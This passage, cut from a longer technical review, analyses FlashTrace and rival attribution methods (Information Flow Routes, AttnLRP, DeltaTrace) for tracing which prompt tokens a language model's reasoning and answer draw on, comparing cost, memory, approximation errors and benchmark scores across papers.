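| 50,000 | 10,650 billion | 2.6 billion | 0.2 billion | 3,790 times |

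Pan and colleagues call the $MN$ term negligible and describe the method as linear in the length of the text, which is right for short spans. But $MN$ is larger than $ND$ whenever the span is longer than the hidden vector, as it already is at 5,000 tokens. For a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, adding up attention weights takes more than ten times as many operations as scoring the vectors. If the reasoning makes up most of the text, doubling its length at that point roughly quadruples the work. A GPU does these simple additions quickly, so the running time may stay close to linear for longer than the operation counts suggest.

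The saving can never exceed $D$, because the ratio $MD/(M+D)$ approaches $D$ as the span grows. Measured savings are much smaller than those in the table, and the largest that Pan and colleagues report is a little over 130 times. This is probably in part because the table's counts leave out computing the vectors $v_j$. Each vector requires multiplying by the model's weight matrices, which takes on the order of $D^2$ operations per source token in each layer. This work doesn't depend on the length of the span, and it is a large part of why one hop takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

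FlashTrace also needs the attention weights for every pair of positions in every layer, which fast implementations of attention normally avoid storing. Pan and colleagues compared storing all the weights with recalculating each layer's weights when needed and then discarding them. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of context, storing the weights took 35.4 GiB of memory and 1.98 seconds. Recalculating them took 13.4 GiB and 2.81 seconds, which is 62% less memory and 42% more time.

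The memory gap between these options grows with the square of the text's length. If the 22 GiB difference is all stored attention weights, a 7,000-token text would need about 257 GiB for them, more than three of the 80 GB GPUs in Pan and colleagues' machine can hold. Recalculation is therefore usually more practical for long reasoning. FlashTrace's other working memory is small, and it grows with the length of the text but not with the length of the target span.

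### Credit lost by stopping early

The five-token example from the previous section shows what we can miss by stopping after a few hops. We treat its direct influences as exact, so the only error comes from stopping. The answer's direct attribution is 0.05 to each of the prompt tokens $a$ and $b$ and the rest to the reasoning, so $\rho_0 = 0.90$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Still on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
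| Answer only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| After one recursive hop | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| After two recursive hops | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0 |

With one recursive hop, $b$ comes out slightly ahead, although $a$ has much more total influence. The remaining 0.42 is on the reasoning token $r_1$, which depends mostly on $a$, and the second recursive hop passes it on. (One recursive hop covers paths with two arrows in CAGE's graph, since the pass that explains the answer already covers one.)

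The untraced credit also gives a check on the ranking. After $K$ recursive hops, $\rho_0\rho_1\cdots\rho_K$ of the credit is still on the reasoning, and no prompt token can gain more than that from further hops. So if one prompt token leads another by more than this share, their order won't change. In the example, $b$ leads by 0.02 with 0.42 still untraced, so the order could change. The package returns a "thinking ratio" with each result, presumably this share, so users could probably check this themselves. The check doesn't cover the errors from summing, which affect the scores in every pass.

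If the reasoning kept 90% of the credit at every hop, one recursive hop would leave 81% untraced, and getting below 5% would take 28 recursive hops. At 50% per hop, it would take four. Pan and colleagues found that the reasoning's share falls between the first pass and the second, on average over 100 MoreHopQA examples, and that credit within the reasoning moves toward its beginning. We would expect both changes if the credit is moving back to the prompt.

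Yuan and colleagues criticize FlashTrace for following too few hops. In their example, the officer's cap ranks 2nd among the image patches when every path counts, but the strongest path alone raises it only to 51st. The 51st place doesn't apply to FlashTrace, which adds up every path of the lengths it covers. The 2nd place isn't a reliable standard either, since long paths can gain weight in Yuan and colleagues' method just by being long.

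### Summing before scoring

The factoring step in FlashTrace is exact because $Z_j$ is the total that source $j$ contributed to the span through that head. The approximation comes from applying the proximity score to the sum, since the score isn't linear.

For example, if two target tokens have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and a source adds $(0.5, 0)$ to each, then scoring the tokens separately gives the source $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for the first and 0 for the second, because its contribution points in the opposite direction to the second token's vector. The total is 0.5. When the tokens are scored jointly, their vectors sum to $(0, 0)$ and the source's contributions sum to $(1, 0)$, so the source's score is $\max(0,\, 0 - 1) = 0$.

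Summing the targets can also give a source credit that it doesn't get when they are scored separately. Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, the targets are 1 and 4, and a source adds 3 to the first target and nothing to the second. It scores 0 on the first because it overshoots by too much, and 0 on the second because it adds nothing. When the targets are summed, it contributes 3 to a total of 5 and scores 3. The sum hides that other sources cancelled most of its effect on the first target.

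A less obvious problem is that tokens with larger vectors count more in the sum. Suppose one target is $(10, 0)$ and comes entirely from source A, while another is $(0, 1)$ and comes entirely from source B. Scoring the targets separately and averaging the shares gives each source half the credit. Summing the targets first gives $(10, 1)$, so A gets 91%. In the recursive pass, vector size also distorts the intended weights, so a reasoning token that got a lot of the credit for the answer may have little effect on the sum if its vector is small.

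Pan and colleagues acknowledge that tokens with opposite meanings could partly cancel, but say they saw no harm in practice, citing FlashTrace's consistent gains across tasks. This evidence is fairly indirect, since good average scores could hide cancellation on particular examples. One could measure cancellation directly by dividing the length of the summed vector by the sum of the lengths of the separate vectors. A ratio near 1 would mean little had cancelled.

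Complete cancellation may be rare, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the vectors at different positions are very similar in direction, at least in the small models they studied. But the part the vectors share then adds up, while the parts that distinguish one token from another may average out. A source can therefore get a high score for contributing something that nearly every position contains. Yuan and colleagues try to avoid this kind of problem in VTRACE by subtracting the average vector first.

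### Credit for borrowed information

By the middle layers, the vector at a position holds information from many earlier positions. FlashTrace gives the position credit for all of it.

Suppose a sentence in the pens prompt ends with a full stop. In the first of two layers, the full stop's vector takes 40% of its content from "5" and 30% from "pens", and keeps 30% of its own. In the second layer, the answer position takes 80% of its content from the full stop and keeps 20% of its own. Suppose also that the answer position reads no other token in either layer. ALTI multiplies the layers' contributions, so it attributes 32% of the answer's content to "5", 24% to "pens" and 24% to the full stop. FlashTrace adds the layers' contributions instead, so the full stop gets all the credit given to earlier text, because it is the only earlier token that the answer position read.

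Multiplying the layers would fix this, but it requires a score for every pair of positions, because any position might pass information on. A 7,000-token text would need about 24.5 million comparisons of long vectors per layer. FlashTrace skips these comparisons, which is part of the reason it saves so much time.

Recursion helps with the reasoning tokens, because the next pass traces the information in their vectors back to its sources. But FlashTrace never makes a prompt token a target, so information that moved from one part of the prompt to another stays credited to the part that later tokens read it from. This often does little harm, for example when a full stop's vector contains information from its own sentence, because the sentence as a whole still gets the right credit. The error is more serious when the question comes after forty web pages and its tokens' vectors already contain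 facts from them. The question may then get credit that belongs to a page, which makes it harder to find the page behind a bad answer.

### Contribution and cause

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that proximity measures how much information a source contributed to a vector, not its causal effect on the output. The two can differ greatly, as the earlier example of three terms shows. There, the term $(-2, 2)$ got no credit. Suppose the next layer uses only the second coordinate, whose total is 2. The other two terms contribute 1 and −1 to it, which cancel, so the uncredited term accounts for everything the model goes on to use.

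ALTI has the same limitation. Ferrando and colleagues note that it leaves out the final step, which turns a vector into a prediction, so it can't explain why a model predicted one class rather than another. FlashTrace doesn't use token probabilities either. It can show what contributed to the vectors around "17", but not why the model wrote "17" rather than "18". It also has no negative scores, so it can't show that a passage counted against the answer, as the method of Liang and colleagues can.

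A model chooses each token from the vector at the previous position, and calculates the vector at the token's own position only afterwards. The paper's pseudocode defines the target as the sum of the vectors at the span's own positions and doesn't mention a shift. This hardly matters for a long span, where the model also uses the vector at nearly every position to choose the next token in the span. For a one-token answer such as "17", the attribution would explain how the model read the answer, but the user wants to know how the model arrived at it.

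Pan and colleagues argue that deletion tests address the worry about causality because the tests intervene on the prompt. This is a fair defence of the ranking as a whole, since if the scores had nothing to do with causes, removing the top-ranked tokens wouldn't lower the probability any faster than removing random ones. But the tests average over many examples and remove 5% of the prompt at each step, so they can't show that a particular word's score reflects its effect.

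### Other ways to combine tokens

In an appendix, Pan and colleagues consider several alternatives to summing the span's vectors. The simplest is to explain only the last token of the response. On HotpotQA this did much worse:

| Target | Recovery rate (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole span | 38.4% | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Last token only | 16.1% | 0.214 | 0.354 |

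This shows that one token isn't enough, but it's a weak test because the last token of a response may well be a full stop or an end marker. Attributing that token would reveal little about where a name or date came from.

A more serious alternative is to score each token separately and average the results, which Pan and colleagues say their Information Flow Routes baseline does. This is much slower because the averaging comes after the proximity score, so the factoring no longer applies. FlashTrace recovered more of the evidence than this baseline on 10 of 11 retrieval tasks. However, the baseline also lacks a recursive hop, so the comparison doesn't show whether summing the vectors first helps or hurts. Testing that would require comparing the two methods without recursion and on the same target span.

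They also considered giving some answer tokens more weight than others, but found no signal for setting the weights that would work across tasks. In the answer "Anna has 17 pens.", a user probably cares most about "17", but FlashTrace gives the full stop the same starting weight. Users can avoid this by marking only "17" as the answer span.

**Tokens or sentences.** FlashTrace can build its target from tokens or whole sentences with the same amount of compute, since either takes one pass. Sentences give coarser but more stable scores, according to Pan and colleagues. All their experiments use tokens, which they call the most demanding case, and they infer without testing that results for sentences "should be at least as strong". This seems plausible for finding the right passage, but a sentence that combines a fact the answer depends on with an irrelevant one can pass credit to both, as in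 the earlier example of Alice's apples.

### Where FlashTrace fails

Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace works best when the evidence is clear and in one place, such as a named person in a HotpotQA paragraph. In one of the two kinds of failure they describe, the evidence is spread over many tokens that each contribute a little. The summed vector mixes these contributions, so each token gets little credit and important ones can drop out of the top ranks. A question about the overall tone of a long report would probably have this problem.

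In the second, formatting marks and connecting words get more credit than their meaning deserves. Pan and colleagues attribute this to these tokens' role in the vectors that feed the target. Some of the extra credit may reflect the borrowed information described above, since Dong and colleagues found that punctuation often collects information from earlier tokens. But Ferrando and Voita found that in Llama 2, the vector of the first full stop in a text passes through most layers almost unchanged, and the full stop functions for later tokens much like the marker at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Credit given to such a token doesn't point to anything in the surrounding sentence.

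They advise treating the scores as a rough guide to location when the evidence is diffuse, and using the exhaustive token-level rollout when precision matters. The rollout avoids summing different tokens' vectors and can follow longer chains. But if it scores each token as their baseline does, which amounts to running FlashTrace on a one-token span, it can still credit a full stop for information that came from other tokens.

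## Approximate and exhaustive tracing compared

FlashTrace saves time by summing the reasoning tokens before scoring them, while the exhaustive token-level rollout scores each token separately. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods to see how much summing reduces quality.

### What the rollout computes

The rollout runs Information Flow Routes once for every token the model wrote. Each run divides that token's credit among all earlier tokens, giving a row of scores. The rollout then passes the answer's credit back along these rows, which is essentially CAGE's path sum with tokens as the units.

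Suppose 70% of the credit for an answer of "17" goes to the "17" at the end of the reasoning and 20% goes to an earlier "12". The rollout divides the 70% among the sources of that "17" and the 20% among the sources of the "12". FlashTrace adds the two tokens' vectors in those proportions and divides the combined 90% among the sources of the sum. The results differ if the two vectors partly cancel or if one is much larger than the other.

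The rollout that Pan and colleagues call exact is exact only relative to the scores from Information Flow Routes. FlashTrace shares the limitations of those scores, so the two methods could agree closely and both be wrong.

### The head-to-head test

The test used 100 MoreHopQA questions with responses from Qwen3-8B. FlashTrace made one recursive hop. Lower is better on every row:

| | Exhaustive rollout | FlashTrace | Difference |
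|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.2 s | 0.72 s | FlashTrace about 15 times faster |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.128 | FlashTrace 10% worse |
| MAS | 0.193 | 0.205 | FlashTrace 6% worse |

On the same task, Information Flow Routes without recursion scores 0.146 on RISE and 0.228 on MAS. FlashTrace therefore keeps about 60% of the rollout's improvement on RISE and two thirds of it on MAS. Pan and colleagues give no error bars, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is noise.

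The table's caption describes the saving as "from hours to seconds", and Pan and colleagues repeat the phrase in their summary for the ICML conference. However, the table shows a drop from eleven seconds to under one. Integrated gradients does take hours on a 5,000-token response, but that is a different method on a much longer text.

The reasoning in this test was short. Pan and colleagues sorted the responses on each task into five groups by reasoning length. The first four groups ran from 46 to 251 tokens for MoreHopQA and from 187 to 399 for variable tracking. The uneven boundaries suggest groups of equal size. If so, about four fifths of the responses on each task had reasoning shorter than these upper limits. FlashTrace's MAS scores were fairly steady across the groups.

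FlashTrace was designed for reasoning longer than that range. With 150 tokens of reasoning, a user who wants the better scores can wait eleven seconds for the rollout. An approximation becomes necessary at several thousand tokens, and Pan and colleagues don't report faithfulness separately for reasoning that long. Vectors have more chance to cancel in a sum of 5,000 than in a sum of 150, so the 10% gap may not hold at that length.

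### Speed on longer text

Pan and colleagues timed attribution for a target span of 5,000 tokens, with the prompt fixed at 100 tokens, on five A800 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes, which they report as a speedup of more than 130 times. In a second test, they fixed the response at 100 tokens and varied the prompt up to 5,000. Neither test combined a long prompt with a long response, as happens when a model reads forty web pages and then reasons at length.

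Information Flow Routes takes 38 minutes to explain all 5,000 tokens one by one. The exhaustive rollout would take at least about as long, because it requires the same 5,000 runs before it can pass any credit back. The two speed results are therefore consistent, with a speedup of about 15 times for a short chain of reasoning and over 130 times for a very long one.

The saving nearly disappears when the baseline explains only a short answer. Pan and colleagues also recorded running times when they repeated HotpotQA on longer prompts:

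| Prompt length | AttnLRP | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.19 s | 5.10 s | 3.58 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.63 s | 12.71 s | 9.12 s |

FlashTrace was only 1.4 times faster than Information Flow Routes in this test, and AttnLRP was three times faster than FlashTrace. In the main tests, the baselines explain only the answer, and the short running times suggest the same setup here. Someone who needs only a single-pass explanation of a brief answer therefore gains little speed from FlashTrace. Its running time also grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the prompt length doubled, somewhat faster than linear growth.

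Liang and colleagues timed FlashTrace on a different GPU, a MetaX C550. With one recursive hop, it took 12.16 seconds for 16 examples, half from MoreHopQA and half from needle retrieval. That is 0.76 seconds per example, close to Pan and colleagues' 0.72.

Some of the older methods were limited by memory before running time became a problem. Integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of the RULER examples, even with 400 GB available, so Pan and colleagues have no faithfulness scores for it. They place it at the far left of their chart of speed against faithfulness, but note that this position isn't a measurement.

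### The main scores

These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with averages over the six needle tasks and the four variable-tracking tasks.

| Task | Method | Recovery rate (higher is better) | RISE (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | Information Flow Routes | 34% | 0.151 | 0.221 |
| | AttnLRP | 19% | 0.242 | 0.401 |
| | FlashTrace | 37% | 0.143 | 0.225 |
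| Variable tracking | Information Flow Routes | 19% | 0.135 | 0.188 |
| | AttnLRP | 20% | 0.335 | 0.558 |
| | FlashTrace | 66% | 0.127 | 0.182 |
| HotpotQA | Information Flow Routes | 27% | 0.074 | 0.166 |
| | AttnLRP | 19% | 0.155 | 0.249 |
| | FlashTrace | 38% | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| MoreHopQA | Information Flow Routes | – | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| | AttnLRP | – | 0.286 | 0.458 |
| | FlashTrace | – | 0.128 | 0.205 |
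| MATH | Information Flow Routes | – | 0.354 | 0.490 |
| | AttnLRP | – | 0.368 | 0.524 |
| | FlashTrace | – | 0.348 | 0.446 |

The three methods that remove or replace text (leave-one-out, ReAGent and context length probing) mostly did worse than Information Flow Routes. On variable tracking they recovered 3 to 6% of the evidence, below the 10% expected from a random ranking. The exception was HotpotQA, where leave-one-out and context length probing each recovered about a third.

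FlashTrace has the best RISE score in every row group, but its lead over Information Flow Routes is usually small. It is about 6% on both needle retrieval and variable tracking, and 2% on MATH. On MAS, Information Flow Routes does better on six of the ten needle and variable-tracking tasks. FlashTrace's ranking is slightly better on most of those six, so its weaker MAS results there are probably due to the sizes of its scores.

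All the methods get similar RISE scores on MATH, from 0.348 to 0.388. Competition problems contain little irrelevant text, so no ranking can separate the important words from the rest very clearly.

FlashTrace's lead was larger on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over RULER, it scored 0.171 on RISE and 0.231 on MAS, while Information Flow Routes scored 0.206 and 0.298. On MATH, FlashTrace scored 0.391 and 0.488, and Information Flow Routes scored 0.435 and 0.603.

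Liang and colleagues later ran FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory. Its RISE scores on variable tracking were only slightly worse than those on Qwen3-8B, but the score worsened from 0.128 to 0.209 on MoreHopQA and from 0.033 to 0.215 on HotpotQA. They reused the stored responses released with FlashTrace, so Qwen3.5-9B was apparently scoring text that another model had written. The attribution method therefore may not account for the whole decline.

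Yuan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with Information Flow Routes while proposing a rival to both, so they had no reason to favour either. They used each method to explain whole responses to questions about images. When they deleted image patches and words together, FlashTrace scored better on all six sets of problems, with an average RISE score of 0.224 against 0.249 (lower is better). When they deleted only image patches, it scored better on five of the six, by smaller margins.

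The largest gap in Pan and colleagues' paper comes from 133 Python code-editing exercises, in which the model writes code from instructions and a partly written file. FlashTrace scored 0.013 on RISE, while two versions of Information Flow Routes scored 0.707 and 0.710. According to the paper, the baselines explained only the last line of the code, but the test scored the full code. Since a last line such as "return result" depends on very little of the instructions, the gap mostly shows that explaining one line is a poor way to explain a whole program.

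The score of 0.013 is also below 0.025, probably the lowest possible score on the usual 20-step test. Pan and colleagues may have used more steps or a different formula for this task, and in either case the score can't be compared with the rest.

### How much recursion contributes

FlashTrace differs from its baselines in two ways, since it sums the target tokens and it also traces credit through the reasoning. To isolate the second, Pan and colleagues varied the number of recursive hops on MoreHopQA:

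| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The first hop barely changes either score, although the paper says that attribution without recursion "performs poorly". The small gain on MAS is gone by the third hop. Pan and colleagues suggest that extra hops add noise.

In the same experiment, the prompt's share of the credit kept growing and was more than half after three hops. So recursion does move credit out of the reasoning, as intended. But RISE depends only on how the prompt tokens rank against each other, and that ranking apparently changed very little.

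Liang and colleagues' results happen to test the same question. On needle retrieval, their recovery rates for the baselines match Pan and colleagues' to rounding, so both papers seem to use the same rules there. But Liang and colleagues gave FlashTrace three recursive hops instead of one. Its recovery rate was one to two percentage points lower on five of the six tasks and slightly higher on the other. With two keys, for example, it fell from 48.3% to 46.3%. The extra hops didn't help, but needle retrieval needs little reasoning, so there isn't much for them to trace.

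The deletion test may be hiding the benefit of recursion. Recursion gives more weight to the reasoning behind the answer, which the test can penalize, as in the earlier example of the brother's age. But the test also rewards a method for explaining any part of the reasoning, which should favour recursion over explaining the answer alone.

It seems more likely that the first pass already gets the ranking mostly right on MoreHopQA, because the reasoning is short and the answer position can still attend to the passages directly. The exhaustive rollout, which does not need to sum vectors, reaches a RISE score of only 0.116. If the zero-hop score of 0.127 is the right starting point, even careful tracing would improve RISE by just 9%.

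That starting point is uncertain because Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace without recursion score 0.146 and 0.127, even though both explain only the answer. The main difference described in the paper is that Information Flow Routes averages the scores of separate tokens, while FlashTrace scores their sum. If 0.146 is the fairer starting point for the rollout, recursion improves RISE by 21%. A score for the rollout with zero hops would show which figure is right.

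FlashTrace probably falls short of the rollout because of the summing, which can introduce new errors at every hop. If the cause were stopping too early, more hops should bring its RISE score closer to the rollout's 0.116, but they move it further away, to 0.133.

**Evidence from images.** Yuan and colleagues got much more from following longer paths. Besides the large gain described earlier, the path sum improved VTRACE's RISE score from 0.362 to 0.327 when they deleted only image patches. Their test also scores the whole response, so such a test can detect a benefit from tracing. VTRACE explained the whole response both with and without the path sum, so its gain can't come just from covering more of the text, as CAGE's gains might.

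Direct influence alone assigns 22% of a generated token's credit to the token immediately before it and 58% to the previous 20 tokens. Information Flow Routes assigns 17% and 53%. When VTRACE sums every path, the preceding token gets 5%, and tokens more than 20 back get 75%. In separate tests of the rankings of image patches and question words, including longer paths gave better scores for both, whether the highest-ranked items were deleted from the input or restored to a masked one.

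This is better evidence for path sums than the MoreHopQA table, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tracing through the written reasoning. VTRACE also traces influence between prompt tokens, then multiplies each token's influence on the target by one plus the influence that the token received from earlier text. This multiplier favours tokens that have gathered a lot of information, and removing the path sum changes it too. FlashTrace has neither feature, so some of the gain may be unrelated to recursion through the reasoning.

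Variable tracking would be a better test of FlashTrace's recursion, because each assignment in the chain leads to the next. FlashTrace also has its largest lead in recovery rate there, but that lead no longer looks like strong support for recursion when one compares the two papers that measured it.

### Two papers with opposite rankings

Both papers tested variable tracking with three parallel chains of two assignments each and selected the top 10% of tokens. For HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues measured the ordinary recovery rate, while Liang and colleagues measured how often a method found every supporting sentence within 30% of the passage.

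| Method | Variable tracking, Pan and colleagues | Variable tracking, Liang and colleagues | HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues | HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 13.6% | 81.2% | 26.8% | 85.4% |
| AttnLRP | 21.2% | 83.4% | 18.9% | 87.5% |
| FlashTrace | 69.8% | 72.4% | 38.4% | 75.0% |
| Context length probing | 13.0% | 29.1% | 33.5% | 64.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 6.0% | 26.7% | 32.9% | 35.4% |
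| ReAGent | 4.5% | 26.7% | 22.2% | 35.4% |

FlashTrace outperforms two baselines in both comparisons in the first paper but scores below the same baselines in both comparisons in the second. On variable tracking, its score is nearly the same in the two papers, while the score for Information Flow Routes is six times higher in the second.

The papers conflict only on variable tracking and HotpotQA recovery, the two places where Liang and colleagues changed which tokens can be ranked. The needle results agree, and the baselines' RISE and MAS scores match to about three decimal places on all 13 tasks. Because these scores match even on HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues' published averages probably cover only the 48 released examples.

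On variable tracking, Pan and colleagues rank all the tokens in the prompt, while Liang and colleagues rank only those in the passage. If most of the 102 tokens that Information Flow Routes ranks in the top 10% come from the question and instructions, excluding those parts would raise its score sharply.

The deletion scores support this explanation. On the task with one chain of four assignments, Pan and colleagues report that Information Flow Routes recovers 25% of the evidence and FlashTrace 76%. Yet Information Flow Routes has the better RISE score, 0.102 against 0.110. The tokens it ranks first must matter to the response even though most of them aren't planted evidence. Words in the question fit that description, because they specify what to find and the model can hardly write the same response without them.

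If this is right, then on variable tracking, recursion mainly moves credit from the question to the passage. It does little to separate evidence from filler within the passage, and single-pass methods do that just as well or better. Someone looking for the web page behind a bad answer could get much of the benefit by leaving the question out of the ranking, which takes no extra computation.

Both papers give the answer as the target on variable tracking, so the choice of target tokens should not account for the difference unless the papers set the answer's boundaries differently. Pan and colleagues count everything after the reasoning as the answer, which can include a full sentence around the variable names. Users of the released FlashTrace package set these boundaries themselves and can also choose two other modes, "ifr-span" and "ifr-matrix". Two researchers can therefore report Information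 Flow Routes scores that they calculated somewhat differently.

On HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues' baselines explain only the answer, whereas Liang and colleagues explain the full response. The reasoning usually restates the facts it uses, so a single-pass method that explains the reasoning can find those facts in the passage without recursion.

The larger budget and the ranking by sentence also affect the HotpotQA results. A method that marks one word in each supporting sentence could get a low recovery rate and still find every sentence. Information Flow Routes also leads FlashTrace by only five examples, with 41 successes out of 48 compared with 36.

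These differences probably explain much of the conflict, though some remains unexplained. Eligible tokens could explain the whole jump from 13.6% to 81.2% only if the question and instructions filled most of the 102 places, and neither paper reports how many they fill. On the single chain of four assignments, FlashTrace's score fell from 75.5% to 68.3% under the rules that raised every baseline. The three hops that Liang and colleagues used may have contributed to the drop, as may a slightly smaller budget, since 10% of the passage is less than 10% of the prompt. Ranking one stored set of scores under both rules would separate these causes from differences in the code.

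### Which figures can be compared

The table below gives the main results. FlashTrace uses one recursive hop unless the row gives another number. The last column applies to comparisons within a row, and recovery figures should not be compared across rows.

| Measure | Exhaustive rollout | FlashTrace | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | Are the figures comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, MoreHopQA | 11.2 s | 0.72 s | – | – | Yes, for short reasoning |
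| Time, 5,000-token target and 100-token prompt | – | under 20 s | over 38 min | – | Yes, if the aim is to explain every token |
| Time, HotpotQA at 2,048 tokens | – | 3.58 s | 5.10 s | 1.19 s | Partly: FlashTrace also traces the reasoning |
| RISE, MoreHopQA | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.286 | Rollout and FlashTrace, yes; the other two explain only the answer |
| MAS, MoreHopQA | 0.193 | 0.205 | 0.228 | 0.458 | Same as for RISE |
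| RISE, image questions, patches and words deleted | – | 0.224 | 0.249 | 0.240 | Yes: all explain the whole response |
| Recovery, variable tracking, whole prompt ranked | – | 69.8% | 13.6% | 21.2% | Yes, but question words may use up the budget |
| Recovery, variable tracking, passage ranked | – | 72.4% (three hops) | 81.2% | 83.4% | Yes, for finding evidence within the passage |
| Recovery, HotpotQA, top 10% of tokens | – | 38.4% | 26.8% | 18.9% | Partly: the baselines explain only the answer |
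| All supporting sentences found, HotpotQA, 30% of passage | – | 75.0% (three hops) | 85.4% | 87.5% | Yes, but there are only 48 examples |

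## Attributing the whole response at once, without recursion

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, avoids recursion by explaining the reasoning and the answer together as one piece of text, whereas FlashTrace starts from the answer and works back through the reasoning. DeltaTrace measures how much less probable that text becomes when chosen prompt tokens are masked, and divides the drop among those tokens.

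Write $x_1$ for the original prompt, $x_0$ for the same prompt with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker, and $y$ for the stored response. The quantity to divide is

$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_0).$$

Suppose Anna's response, "3 times 4 is 12. 12 + 5 = 17", has a log-probability of −2 with the prompt intact and −14 with the prompt masked (the figures are invented). Then $\Delta F$ is 12, and DeltaTrace might attribute 4 of this to "3", 3 to "4", 3 to "5" and 2 to "pens".

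The response is the same in both runs, so DeltaTrace assigns no credit to the reasoning and needs no second hop to pass credit back to the prompt. But it omits the third route of influence, through the written text. It therefore credits a prompt token that led only to a digression in the same way as one that the answer relied on.

### Slopes from finite changes

Ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives, which describe the effect of a tiny change. Masking a token is a large change, so estimating its effect from a derivative can be very inaccurate. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ from the background section has a derivative of 0 at $x = 2$. DeltaTrace would instead use the slope of the straight line between the function's values at 0 and 2, which is $1/2$. Multiplying this slope by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

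The idea comes from DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) and tested on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference and passes finite-change slopes backward. Liang and colleagues add rules for operations in language models where several inputs change together. The full procedure is:

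1. Run the model on the original prompt followed by the stored response.
2. Run it on the masked prompt followed by the same response.
3. For each operation inside the model, use its values from both runs to find slopes that turn the changes in its inputs into the change in its output.
4. Start at the response's log-probability with a slope of 1 and work backward, multiplying by these local slopes.
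5. At each masked token, multiply the resulting slopes by the difference between the original embedding and the marker's embedding, and add up the results.

Attention is the most important case with two changing inputs, because it multiplies an attention weight by a value. Suppose masking is responsible for a difference in both: the weight is 0.2 in the masked run and 0.6 in the original, and the value is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace multiplies each input's change by the average of the other input over the two runs:

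| Slopes used | Credit to the weight | Credit to the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two runs | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Derivatives at the original point | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.4 |

Derivatives overstate the change by 50%. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give a similar example in which derivatives assign 360 in credit to a product of 180. They halve the derivatives, as AttnLRP does. Halving gives the right total when both inputs are zero in the reference, as in their example. Here, halving would give 1.2, which is too low.

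The weight's share of the credit goes to the tokens that determined where the model attended, such as "How many pens". Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace miss this kind of influence.

Because attention weights sum to one, one source can gain weight only if others lose it. DeltaTrace therefore averages the slopes arriving at all the attention weights for a position and subtracts that average from each slope, so a source gets credit for attracting attention only if attending to it helps the response more than attending elsewhere. The average weights each source by the logarithmic mean of its attention in the two runs (about 0.36 for attention weights of 0.2 and 0.6). The same rule applies to the model's last step, where a softmax produces the next-token probabilities.

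### Why the scores add up

Liang and colleagues prove that the token scores always sum to $\Delta F$. The proof needs only one property of the local slopes: for an operation with inputs $u_j$ and output $v$, they must reproduce the output's change exactly,

$$\Delta v = \sum_j D_j\, \Delta u_j,$$

where $D_j$ holds the slopes for input $j$. Let $m_v$ be the slope from $v$ to the response's log-probability, so that $v$ holds credit of $m_v^{\top}\Delta v$, the sum of each coordinate's slope times its change. Substituting the first equation gives

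$$m_v^{\top}\Delta v = \sum_j \big(m_v^{\top} D_j\big)\,\Delta u_j.$$

The bracket is the slope that input $j$ receives, so the right-hand side is the credit that the operation passes to its inputs, which equals the credit it held. At the start, the log-probability holds all of $\Delta F$. Repeating the substitution moves this total down through the model to the embeddings, summing credit wherever one vector feeds several operations. Tokens that are the same in both runs have no change, so they receive no credit.

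Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, reaches its total only approximately in practice, whereas DeltaTrace reaches it exactly, apart from rounding.

Once the two runs have fixed the local slopes, the scores for the reasoning and the answer add up to the scores for the whole response. A second backward pass from the answer alone would therefore show how much of a token's score came from the answer. This would reveal tokens whose scores came mostly from a digression, but it would miss evidence that reached the answer through the written reasoning.

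### Support and opposition

A positive DeltaTrace score means that the token made the response more probable than it would be with the marker in its place, and a negative score means that the token made it less probable. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage mentions a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton, and the prompt refers to "the author of the play". Both names are candidate answers, and the phrase specifies which role is relevant. If the response names Shakespeare, Walton's name may have a negative score because it is a competing answer.

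The scores are in nats, the units of natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the response. Because all the scores are shares of one total, they can be summed over a name, a sentence or a page. If "William" gets 0.5 and "Shakespeare" gets 1.9, the full name contributed 2.4 nats. But positive and negative scores cancel, so a sentence with one token at +3 and another at −3 totals zero, although both tokens mattered. This can also happen within a single token's score, if the token supports one part of the response and opposes another.

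The published tests provide little evidence about whether the negative scores are correct. For MAS, Liang and colleagues set negative scores to zero. For RISE, they mask tokens with negative scores last, but the evaluation code removes any rise in the response's score. A direct test would mask only those tokens and check whether the response becomes more probable.

### Results on two models

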